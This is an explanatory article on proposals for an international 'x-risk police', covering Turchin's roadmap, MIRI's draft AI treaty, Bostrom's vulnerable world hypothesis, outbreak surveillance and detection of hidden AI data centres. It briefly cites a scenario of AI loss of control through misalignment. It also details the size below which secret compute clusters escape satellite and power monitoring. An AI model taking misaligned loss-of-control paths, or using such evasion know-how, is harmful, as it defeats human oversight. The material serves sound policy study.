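# A worldwide authority against existential risks: proposals for an "x-risk police" and the powers it would need

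## What has been proposed, and by whom

A worldwide authority against existential risks, informally called the "x-risk police", is a proposed international body that would watch for dangers to humanity as a whole, respond to them within hours or days, and stop laboratories whose work could cause a global catastrophe. No such body exists, though many agencies do one part of the job, such as collecting disease reports or inspecting chemical plants. The proposal would combine these parts so that the organisation that learns of a danger can also declare an emergency and send people to end it.

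*Existential Risk* (Global Priorities Project, 2017) defines an existential risk as a threat of premature human extinction, or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's potential for a good future. The definition includes disasters that people survive, such as a collapse after which they could never rebuild society, or permanent enslavement by a malicious AI, an example from *The Time of Perils* (2025), a working paper of the Institute for Futures Studies. Global catastrophic risk is a wider category, and *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) sets its threshold at the loss of a tenth or more of the world's population. An emergency body would struggle to keep the two categories apart. Nobody can tell from the first few hundred cases of a new disease whether it will die out or kill billions, so an authority that waited for proof of an existential threat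 would usually act too late.

The proposals stress laboratories because the worst biological and AI risks seem to lie there. The Global Priorities Project considers a natural pandemic very unlikely to cause human extinction. Of 833 recorded plant and animal extinctions since 1500, biologists ascribe only 31 to infectious disease, and none of the mammals or amphibians on the list lived all over the globe, as humans do. A natural pathogen that kills its hosts quickly also has less time to spread, but biotechnology may let people design pathogens that avoid this trade-off. In this debate, a dangerous laboratory is any biological or AI site whose work could plausibly cause a global catastrophe, by accident or by intent.

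### Turchin's roadmap

The phrase "x-risk police" goes back at least to Alexey Turchin's *All Possible Ways to Prevent Human Extinction Risks* (2017), a one-page map that he worked on from 2014 to 2017. Turchin, a transhumanist who also writes on life extension, wanted to collect every known idea for preventing extinction, from bunkers to messages for aliens. In *Roadmap*, Turchin (2015) offered readers 50 dollars for each new idea he accepted, up to 500 dollars in all, and soon complained that he had spent twice the prize fund.

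One box on the map has the title "Worldwide risk prevention authority". Below it, under "X-risk police", stand five entries:

- a centre for quick response
- a task force
- worldwide video surveillance
- robots for "emergency liquidation"
- a narrow AI expert system on existential risks, meaning software that advises on this one subject and has no general intelligence

The map gives only these labels and doesn't describe a design for any of them. ("Liquidation" is probably meant in the Russian civil-defence sense of dealing with an accident and its aftermath.) Other boxes list technology bans, a "Super-UN", international law on existential risks and control systems like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Together, the boxes suggest a police force that would enforce rules made by other bodies.

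*Plan of Action to Prevent Human Extinction Risks*, Turchin's essay explaining the map, divides the work into five steps. Step 1 is understanding the risks, and Step 2 is promotion, funding and building infrastructure. Step 3 is prevention with the technology of the day, such as bans and video surveillance. Step 4 relies on future technology, and Step 5 is a civilisation that almost nothing could destroy. The map dates Step 3 to 2025–2050 and Step 4 to 2050–2100. *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks* (Turchin, 2018) also gives an order for building international control: scientific research, then international laws, then a global risk prevention authority, and finally "active shields", advanced technologies that would police other technologies. Since the shields belong to Step 4, the authority falls in Step 3. The period the map gives for Step 3 has already begun, though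 Turchin allows that his dates could move by decades.

In the 2018 paper, Turchin argues that the authority would have to cover the whole planet. He sees prevention as keeping dangerous technologies and dangerous actors from meeting, which happens, for example, when a terrorist obtains a virus or a programmer overestimates his ability to control an AI. Such meetings become more likely as technology gets cheaper and more people can use it, so preventing them takes more control. Turchin defines control as the ability to monitor, envision and act on many potential and actual sources of risk. If control is strong in some countries and weak in others, the weak ones become "havens" for dangerous work. Some states would themselves need controlling, and he names rogue states, failed states and "wannabe" superpowers.

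The strength of the argument depends on the danger. One haven with a competent pathogen laboratory could undo the entire scheme. A gap matters less for AI, at least while the most advanced systems need thousands of specialised chips, because a country without those chips makes a poor refuge. The definition of control also requires monitoring, which is a hard problem. Turchin asks how anyone would distinguish a scientist working on a safe viral vector (a virus adapted to carry genes into cells) from one working on a dangerous flu virus, but he does not answer.

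He also offers an alternative to the central authority, decentralised monitoring, in which local police, local health authorities, professional colleagues, whistle-blowers and even volunteer hackers would each watch their own surroundings, and anyone who identified a risk would receive a prize. The option grew out of the 2015 contest. In the discussion under Turchin's call for ideas, one commenter asked whether risk control could work without a centre, as bitcoin works without a central bank, then gave the counter-example of a group like ISIS, or a rogue state, building a doomsday machine or virus. The reply was that the scientific community could predict risks but enforcement would need a central power, and somebody would then have to stop that power from causing catastrophes itself.

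Three years later Turchin reached much the same conclusion. He thinks decentralised control copes better with new risks, because governments are too inert to adapt to them, but that its main weakness is enforcement against actors who insist on secrecy and sovereignty. The *Plan of Action to Prevent Human Extinction Risks* gives centralised and decentralised control the same 10 percent chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise be certain. The figure is a guess, but the reasons behind it are more useful: although central control needs no social or technical invention, nations are bad at uniting, an attempt to unite them by force could start a world war, and any centralised system can fail.

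In 2018 he himself preferred a mixture, starting with international cooperation and decentralised monitoring, followed by a strong "super UN" based on world democracy, and later a limited AI built for surveillance and prediction. He also observed that every version of prevention he considered leads to almost the same end point, a global control system that runs on surveillance and some form of AI. He conceded that the plan "has no agent". It describes what humanity as a whole could do, but humanity is not currently united enough to do it.

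### Older and milder relatives

Parts of the idea are at least a decade older than the map. In 2004 Richard Posner, an American federal judge, published *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*, a book about four risks that "could end advanced human civilization or worse" (Parson 2007, *The Big One*). They included asteroids, runaway scientific experiments and bioterrorism. According to Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*, when Posner presented the book in Washington, his first example was a plague released by terrorists that kills 100 million Americans.

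According to a hostile review in Mises Daily, Posner's remedies included an "international EPA" (a worldwide environmental protection agency) against global warming, a federal agency to weigh the costs and benefits of each risky experiment, and less liberty in exchange for more security against terrorists. The reviewer's tone is a reason for some caution about the wording, but the list shows that Posner was far from proposing a single authority. He gave each danger its own remedy, and the office that would review experiments was national.

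In 2017 the Global Priorities Project came closer to proposing a single body when it described a possible UN Office of Existential Risk Reduction. The office would support research, connect it with the parts of the UN that deal with states engaged in risky activities, and raise the alarm if a new danger appeared. It might begin as a team inside an existing UN body. The proposal gives it no inspectors and no power to stop anyone. The Project acknowledged that a weak institution could leave everyone else feeling that the problem was no longer theirs. *Global Governance and the Emergence of Global Institutions for the 21st Century* (Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff, 2019) approached the same dangers through a comprehensive reform of global governance.

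The Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA), a British free-market think tank, opposes this whole approach. It accepts that catastrophic risks are growing and that Covid-19 was a warning, but unlike Turchin it concludes that top-down planning is inflexible and mostly ineffective against such risks. It argues that policymakers should rely on decentralised decisions, enterprise and innovation instead of "global government". The dispute resembles the one in Turchin's comment thread, and the same counter-example applies. Enterprise may well produce a vaccine faster than a ministry would, but it has no obvious way to close a laboratory whose owner refuses.

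### Two designs for AI

Turchin thought an international control system was best suited to weapons of mass destruction and asteroids, and looked to a beneficial superintelligence for protection against dangerous AI. Later writers on AI risk want an international institution to provide that protection instead, because they do not trust anyone to build a safe superintelligence in time. They also describe what the institution would consist of more fully than he did.

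In *Taking control*, written for the governments about to meet at the UK AI Safety Summit, Miotti and Wasil (2023) proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. It would be the only organisation allowed to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that surpasses human performance. Scientists from all the signatory countries would study how to control very capable systems, working in a closed facility with an isolated network and security clearances. MAGIC would also enforce limits on the computing power that everyone else may use to train AI, and maintain the means to halt a project or withdraw a system in an emergency. If its researchers and world leaders became convinced that they could build powerful systems safely, MAGIC would build them, so the authority that polices AI development could also end up running the most dangerous AI laboratory.

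In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Every member would renounce superintelligence, defined as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The members would form a coalition with two bodies. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would set policy by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work, with divisions for tracking chips, verifying how their owners use them, controlling research and pooling information. The Council would appoint a Director-General to head the Technical Body for a four-year term, renewable once, and could recall him or her. Either the United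 States or China could veto the Technical Body's decisions.

Scher and colleagues defend the Council's small size by arguing that these two countries lead the field and that a treaty with few decision-makers can change quickly. Other powerful states might join the Council later. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a parallel text, uses the name ISIA for the agency that the November draft calls the Technical Body. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. They also expect several agreements to divide up the contents of their draft, as happened with nuclear weapons, where separate treaties created the inspectorate, banned proliferation and cut arsenals.

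### The bodies that already exist

A new authority could copy, borrow from or compete with existing institutions, the most powerful of which is the UN Security Council. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Council can order binding sanctions or authorise force, though any of its five permanent members can veto such a decision. Its mandate is international peace and security, and the Global Priorities Project calls it debatable whether that covers existential risk.

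The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose statute dates from 1956, inspects nuclear sites to check that states do not divert material to weapons. It negotiates the details of inspection with each country separately. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does similar work for the treaty that bans chemical weapons. In a survey first published in 2019, Rhodes and Kemp put its staff at about 500 and its budget at about 70 million euros a year.

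The World Health Organization's (WHO) International Health Regulations oblige states to report unusual disease outbreaks on their territory that might become an international emergency, whatever the origin. The WHO's head can declare a public health emergency of international concern. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it has hardly any organisation behind it. Rhodes and Kemp found that it had a support unit of three people and no system for verifying that members comply. States tried to negotiate one, but the talks failed in the early 2000s.

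None of these institutions holds the combined mandate the proposals call for. Rhodes and Kemp surveyed the governance of global catastrophic risks, from asteroids to pandemics, and found no central body with the power to foresee them or coordinate the response. They also found that international law did not directly govern the development of human-level AI.

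## Why some argue that ordinary policing and diplomacy are not enough

The best-known argument that some technology could defeat both policing and diplomacy comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which also do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

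Bostrom's main example is an imagined history in which nuclear bombs are easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and physicists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded his colleagues to stay silent without telling them the secret. The American government might have closed every university physics department, but some of the expelled students would have guessed why, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. Confiscating the world's glass would also have failed. Sooner or later, extortionists or people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities. Bostrom thinks humanity escaped this history by luck.

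### The hypothesis and the types of vulnerability

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines that condition, which is the present one, by three features:

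- Limited preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
- Limited global governance. No reliable mechanism gets states to cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motives. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

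"Devastation" here means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. This is much less severe than an existential catastrophe. Bostrom chose this threshold because he expects even people who are suspicious of surveillance to accept a good deal of it if nothing else would prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. He also mentions a stricter version of his hypothesis for existential catastrophes, and the case for an authority confined to existential risks would depend on that version being true.

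The cheap bomb is an example of what Bostrom calls a Type 1 vulnerability, in which mass destruction becomes too easy for individuals or small groups. The easier a weapon is to make, the less destructive it has to be to threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could instead make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom would expect civilisation to last only a few years, because only one group anywhere would have to succeed. Punishment does not deter people who accept their own ruin, so states would have to catch them while they were still preparing. Bostrom calls this preventive policing.

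Type 2a, the "safe first strike", concerns powerful actors with strong reasons to use a destructive capability. During the Cold War, each superpower knew that the other's missile submarines would survive a surprise attack and could retaliate. If some invention had made submarines easy to track, each side might have struck first out of fear that the other was about to. Domestic policing does little to prevent this kind of disaster, because the danger comes from states. Bostrom thinks it could make matters worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people. The proposed remedy is global governance strong enough to prohibit the weapon and check that no one has it.

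In Type 2b, or "worse global warming", many people each do a little harm for a little gain. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive that emissions that would warm ours by 3°C would warm it by 15 or 20°C. The police would not need to stop every polluter in advance, because emissions take time to build up and a few offenders would not matter. The hard part would be getting enough states to agree on the rules and follow them, so this scenario again calls mainly for global governance.

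The remaining type, Type 0, is the accident that nobody foresaw. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons, but the bomb produced 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. A similar mistake in the wartime calculation of whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere might have ended life on Earth in 1945. Better policing or governance would not obviously prevent such accidents, since by definition even well-coordinated people would have judged the risk worth taking. More caution would help, but only if something also stopped less cautious people from taking the same risk later.

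Some dangers need both remedies. If a single malicious person could start a pandemic that kills billions, every state would have to police its own territory almost perfectly, and some would refuse, perhaps because their constitutions protect privacy. Bostrom compares such a state to a failed state that shelters pirates, which is close to what Turchin meant by a haven. In this scheme, states would do the policing, and the worldwide authority would mainly inspect their police forces and compel unwilling states to act.

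### The Panopticon and its price

Bostrom illustrates very intensive policing with a hypothetical "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software analyzes the video and audio in real time and, if it detects something suspicious, sends the feed to a monitoring station. A "freedom officer" there can question the wearer through the tag, ask for a better view, or send a police unit or a drone. People may remove the tag only in places that have enough sensors of their own.

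Bostrom chose the Orwellian names deliberately, and he says that the details are only an illustration. He doesn't recommend building the system. He concludes that the hypothesis gives one reason for surveillance and global governance, that this reason is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable, and that other considerations, including the danger of despotism, might outweigh it. Readers can understandably mistake the Panopticon for a proposal, because the paper's summary states that a general defence against easy mass destruction "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". That sentence describes what complete protection would require and leaves open whether such protection would justify the surveillance.

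In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Nick Bostrom writes that if the cost fell to around 140 dollars per person per year, the world could monitor everybody for less than 1 percent of world GDP. Whether this is true depends on the measure of GDP, which he doesn't specify. With about 7.7 billion people in 2019, the bill would have been about 1.08 trillion dollars. That was about 1.2 percent of world GDP at market exchange rates (around 88 trillion dollars), but about 0.8 percent at purchasing power parity (roughly 130 trillion dollars), which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. Purchasing power parity is a fair guide to the wages of local officers, but not to the cost of imported cameras and chips, for which poor countries pay world prices.

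The figure of 140 dollars per person per year assumes future prices, and it would pay for few staff. If an officer costs 14,000 dollars a year, one officer for every hundred citizens would use up the whole budget before anyone had bought a camera, so software would have to do nearly all the monitoring. The burden would also be heavier in poorer countries. In a country with an income of 700 dollars per person, the system would cost a fifth of everything the country produces.

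### How reliable the policing would have to be

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. He has no count to support this figure, but argues that people vary so much that, for almost any action, however self-defeating, a few will choose it. The figure is still useful for working out how effective policing would have to be.

Suppose that one in a million of the world's 8.2 billion people, or 8,200 people, had the means to destroy the world and each tried once a year. If each attempt has a probability *p* of getting past the police, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^8200. To keep that chance below 1 percent, the police could miss no more than about one attempt in 800,000. A force that stopped 99.9 percent of attempts would let through about eight a year. At 99.99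 percent, the yearly chance of a catastrophe would still be 56 percent. Even a risk of 1 percent a year compounds to 63 percent over a century. Bostrom and van der Merwe wrote in *How vulnerable is the world?* (2021) that, for a technology this easy and destructive, even one person who evaded surveillance would be too many.

False alarms would also be a problem. Bostrom expects that after a few great cities were destroyed, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. With 8,200 plotters, that would mean imprisoning 820,000 innocent people. To stay within this ratio, the system could wrongly condemn at most one person in 10,000, and it would also have to catch almost every plotter.

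The example is deliberately harsh. Real plotters are often incompetent, and if only one attempt in a hundred would work without any police, the police could miss one in about 8,000. Limiting the number of people who have the means would ease the demands on the police much more. In the table, the assumption is still that one person in a million would use them.

| People with the means | Expected would-be destroyers | Attempts the police could miss, for a yearly risk under 1 percent |
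|---|---|---|
| 8.2 billion | 8,200 | 1 in 800,000 |
| 1 million | 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | all of them |

If only 10,000 specialists could make a dangerous pathogen, the chance that even one of them wanted to destroy the world would be about 1 percent. Ordinary background checks would then do more good than making everyone wear a camera. The 1 percent estimate assumes that specialists are no more murderous than anyone else, but a person who wants to start a plague has a reason to train for the job. Bostrom therefore favours closer screening of applicants to certain laboratories. Since the anthrax attacks of 2001, American institutions that handle dangerous pathogens have had to assess the staff who get access to them, and federal agencies vet those people too. He worries that other countries may be laxer, and that the rules mostly control samples of microbes,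 while the danger lies increasingly in information. He also expects the ability to make such pathogens to stay limited to specialists only temporarily, perhaps for several years, because techniques that begin in specialised laboratories tend to get easier.

Few organisations can build the most advanced AI systems, so the number of apocalyptic individuals matters less for AI. The main problem is incentives. Bostrom gives the race to superintelligence as a real-world case of Type 2a, in which a leading developer may have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless. A handful of companies and governments can in principle make an agreement and submit to inspection, and inspecting them is far less intrusive than watching billions of people.

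This advantage could disappear if developers publish their models. Michael Nielsen, in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), expects that unfunded and perhaps anonymous groups will build open-source AI and do substantial harm with it. An AI disaster could also happen without anyone intending it, and screening people for apocalyptic motives would not prevent that. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a future "state of vulnerability" in which an AI system is capable enough, and has enough access to resources, that misalignment or a malfunction could lead to a loss of control.

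### Is the world actually vulnerable?

The claim that some possible worlds could survive only with much stronger policing and global governance is easy to confuse with the claim that our world is one of them.

The first claim is close to true by definition. A technology counts as a Type 1 vulnerability only if it would devastate civilisation under present conditions, and weak policing is one of those conditions. Critics sometimes object that vaccines or masks could stop an engineered plague without any surveillance, but a plague that could be stopped that way in time would not be a Type 1 vulnerability. The definition therefore rules out the objection, but it cannot show that any such technology exists. Bostrom calls this an open question, and adds only that it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false.

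Nielsen gives the opposite view a name, the Friendly World Hypothesis: it is extremely unlikely that people will ever gain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even under semi-anarchic conditions. He regards the two hypotheses as ends of a continuum, and he doesn't think anyone can test them in the usual way, because they concern all the technologies that people might ever develop. Long survival is not much reassurance either. Nature tries out combinations of matter at random, whereas an adversary who understands the chemistry can search for the dangerous ones. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium, where fire is unknown and seems impossible until the inhabitants learn enough chemistry to start one that spreads across the whole surface. (He has not done the detailed calculations.)

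He also points out that how dangerous a technology is depends on its surroundings as well as on physics. Whether a molecule can start a pandemic depends partly on people's immune systems, and fire is a smaller threat to a city with fire brigades and fireproof materials. This seems to be the best hope for anyone who dislikes the Panopticon, because a society that builds its defences early enough may turn a black ball grey. But the defences have to be in use everywhere before an attack.

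The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In a 2018 blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, whether with guns, germs or computers. He quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of the lethality of weapons through history. The index rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. One reader objected that someone who steals a weapon doesn't pay what it cost to develop.

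The missing trend is a good reason to doubt that the world is already moving towards easy mass destruction, and so a reason not to make very large sacrifices for protection now. It is weaker evidence against a sudden discovery. Nobody could have predicted the atomic bomb from a chart of weapons drawn in 1930, and even in 1945 Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, said as an expert in explosives that it would never go off.

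Hanson's second objection is harder to answer. He worries that very unlikely disasters make bad policy, just as lawyers say bad cases make bad law. An extreme scenario that would justify more government has a counterpart in which a world government does the damage, and nobody knows how to weigh one against the other. Bostrom admits that he says almost nothing about the downsides. He could reply that he never claimed to have done this weighing, which is fair but doesn't solve the problem. The objection is strongest against the Panopticon and very weak against background checks in pathogen laboratories.

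Others accept the hypothesis as a serious possibility but dispute the remedies. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes that researchers map the "tech tree", showing which technologies lead to which others, instead of drawing balls blindly. People could then find the black balls in advance and leave them in the urn. A partial map would help an authority decide which laboratories to watch, but it would also help the people the authority was watching for. Bostrom warns that risk assessment can itself spread dangerous information, and that it reduces risk only if it leads to some other countermeasure. Ćirković also draws a comparison with a car mechanic, who can repair a complicated machine because he knows how its parts fit together. The comparison is not very convincing, since the mechanic works on a car that somebody has already built.

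Ćirković also wants to study the apocalyptic residual and make it smaller. He suspects that totalitarianism radicalises many of the people in this group. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after the character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who betrays humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death. If he is right, heavy surveillance could produce more of the people it is meant to catch. A novel is weak evidence for this, but the idea is plausible enough to be worth studying properly.

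Bostrom responds to plans for shrinking the residual by arguing that halving it would reduce the Type 1 risk by perhaps 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many destroyers a given technology would require. If the number required is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, and so on upwards, then cutting the residual from 8,200 destroyers to 4,100 lowers the risk by about 8 percent. By the same reasoning, if surveillance doubled the residual, the risk would rise by only about 8 percent, so Ćirković's vicious circle would not by itself defeat the case for surveillance. Ćirković offers his proposals as additions to Bostrom's, and they make most sense that way.

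In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, David Manheim argues that civilisation could collapse without any "black ball" (a single technology that by default destroys it), because ordinary useful technologies accumulate into systems that nobody can keep running. If a system needs all of its hundred parts, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of failing, the system has a 63 percent chance of failing. Real systems also have hidden connections. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from one factory, which the disaster had shut down.

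Preventive policing does nothing about this danger, because nobody intends the harm. Manheim thinks global governance and limits on technology would plausibly help, as would investment in resilience, which individual firms neglect because they would bear only part of the losses from a wider collapse. His hypothesis depends on assumptions that could be wrong. For example, engineers might learn to spot fragility in advance, and computer networks are already robust because people designed them to be. He considers his hypothesis compatible with Bostrom's. If both are right, an authority that only watched people would miss a large part of the problem.

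Bostrom doubts that states could safely wait until a civilization-destroying technology came into view, because they might have only hours or days of warning. For example, a laboratory might publish a new technique, and soon afterwards a blogger might explain how anyone could use it for mass murder. Surveillance on the scale of the Panopticon and an effective global institution would each take many years to build. Decades of fear during the Cold War produced only limited nuclear disarmament, though he concedes that states did deal successfully with ozone depletion. He considers building the capacity in advance and leaving most of it unused, which would save time in an emergency but would also leave a tool of oppression ready for whoever took power.

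For now, Bostrom and van der Merwe suggest starting with narrower measures in the fields where a black ball seems most likely. They would give the Biological Weapons Convention more money and powers of verification, license do-it-yourself genetic engineering, and restrict DNA synthesis machines to a few closely monitored providers. They warn that such measures cover only some scenarios and might not work for long. While the measures do work, few people have the means to cause mass destruction, so even fairly ordinary policing can be enough.

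## How the authority would learn of a danger

Even narrow measures like these depend on someone noticing that a laboratory has broken the rules or that a new disease is spreading. A worldwide reporting system exists for disease, and researchers have measured how fast parts of it work. Most of the equivalent system for AI exists only in proposals.

### Disease outbreaks

A warning of an outbreak usually starts when a sick person goes to a clinic. A health worker takes a sample, a laboratory tests it, and local officials report the result to the national government. Under the International Health Regulations, the government then assesses the event with a standard decision chart. If the event might be a public health emergency of international concern, the government has 24 hours from that assessment to notify the WHO, according to the amended Regulations in the European Commission's *Annex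 to the Proposal for a Council Decision authorising Member States* (2024). The deadline does not cover the time before the assessment, when an outbreak can spread unnoticed for months.

The WHO need not wait for a government to report a danger. Article 9 of the Regulations lets it gather information from news outlets and other unofficial sources, according to *The WHO Disease Outbreak News during the Covid-19 pandemic*. If a report looks worrying, the WHO asks the government to verify it and offers to help assess the danger. If the government refuses the offer and the risk is serious enough, the WHO "should" tell other states what it knows. Before the 2024 amendments, the Regulations said only that it "may". The WHO generally cannot share a government's official notification with other states until it declares an emergency. This probably encourages governments to report early, but their neighbours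 may hear late. In 2026 Medicus Mundi International, a network of health organisations, asked for more information about verification requests that go unanswered for more than 24 hours.

*Timeliness of the outbreak surveillance and response process* (Moussana, Diallo and colleagues, 2026) covers 83 outbreaks that African governments reported for 2024. Detection took a median of 4 days, notification typically followed within a day, and laboratory confirmation took a median of 3 days from sampling. But detecting Marburg virus took 18 days, and notification of meningitis took 103 days.

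The 4-day figure is weaker evidence of fast detection than it seems. Moussana and colleagues count an outbreak as detected when its first case arrives at a health facility, even if nobody there recognises the disease, and governments supplied the dates themselves in a questionnaire. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, which covers 41 events in five countries, gives median detection times of 4 days for respiratory outbreaks, 6 for viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Lassa, and 16 for vaccine-preventable diseases. The slowest detection took 157 days.

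Ebola had been spreading in the Democratic Republic of the Congo for about three months when the country declared an outbreak on 15 May 2026. Genetic sequencing indicates that the outbreak began in February, as Bagalwa and Banchereau (2026) reported in *WHO says Congo's fast-moving Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared*, though allAfrica's *Congo's Ebola Epidemic May Have Gone Undetected for Months* (2026) describes the exact start as still debated. Health workers mistook some early cases for malaria or typhoid, and the first tests were for a more common type of Ebola, not the rare Bundibugyo virus responsible. By 7 August the country had 4,209 confirmed cases and 1,916 deaths, according to Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola outbreak may have begun in February* (2026). An engineered virus that, unlike Ebola, travelled through the air, and that caused ordinary symptoms and escaped existing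 tests, could spread much further in three months.

The WHO runs Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), which scans large volumes of public information in near real time, to detect outbreaks sooner. More than 110 member states use it, according to EMPHNET's *WHO upgrades its public health intelligence system to boost global health security*, and the latest version uses AI to help with the scanning. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO, 2025) compared reporting times before and after it trained officials in 17 countries. Reporting times fell from 14 days to 11 in countries that used EIOS frequently, from 27 to 19 in moderate users, and from 13 to 7 in countries that used it only ad hoc. Oddly, the ad hoc users improved the most proportionally. Countries that adopt a new system may also be improving in other ways, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from EIOS.

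Scanning the news works only after people have fallen ill and somebody has written about it. Testing sewage can give an earlier warning, because infected people shed many viruses in their stool, sometimes before they have symptoms. A targeted test finds only the pathogens it was designed to detect. Metagenomic sequencing reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, so it can in principle reveal a new or altered virus. But the virus may make up only a tiny share of the fragments. If its share is one in a hundred million, a laboratory has to read a billion fragments to expect ten from the virus.

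The laboratory also has to do this quickly, because daily sewage sampling would be of little use to an emergency body if results took weeks. In the African data, confirming polio took a median of 47 days from sampling. Moussana and colleagues suggest several likely reasons, including backlogs, supply problems and the need to send some viruses to specialised laboratories for sequencing. They add that funding cuts have reduced environmental surveillance for polio.

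All these methods find a pathogen after it has started to infect people. Finding the laboratory beforehand is much harder, because a building where people make dangerous viruses can look like one where they make vaccines. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how defectors exposed a secret Soviet biological weapons programme that the Biological Weapons Convention had failed to detect.

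### Chips, electricity and buildings

Large AI projects are easier to detect. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) ask how small a hidden data centre must be to escape each detection method. They measure size in H100-equivalents, a unit named after a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

The supply chain is the best place to start tracking AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips, three firms make the special memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine essential for printing the chips' circuits. Inspectors at these few sites could follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre. Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten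 think that investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest. Knowing who owns the chips also isn't enough to locate them.

Satellites can help find large data centres, mainly by showing their cooling equipment. A centre with 10,000 H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts of power, and its cooling equipment is unusually large for the size of the building. With 1,000 H100s, the rooftop equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may have better methods.

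Electricity records have the same problem. A data centre draws steady power day and night, unlike an office, but so do cryptocurrency mines and refrigerated buildings. A state could also generate the power itself. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers could supply. They also note that the amount of computation chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, the same computation would take about a tenth of the electricity after five years.

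These limits matter because a fairly small cluster can do a lot of training. The MIRI draft agreement would ban training runs of more than 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations). Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, the most they would allow outside monitored sites, would need two years to reach this limit. The table extends their calculation to larger clusters, assuming that speed rises in proportion to the number of chips.

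| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | large cooling plant | about 1 day |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | chillers like a hospital's | about 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | nothing distinctive; fits in a 12-metre container | about 4 months |
| 16 | under 0.1 MW | nothing distinctive | 2 years |

A cluster that satellites would probably miss could therefore break the limit in less than two weeks. The table's figures also apply only if nobody is trying to hide a cluster. If a state were trying to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a secret cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Tracking chips from the factory onwards would prevent new secret clusters, but it would not cover chips hidden before the tracking began.

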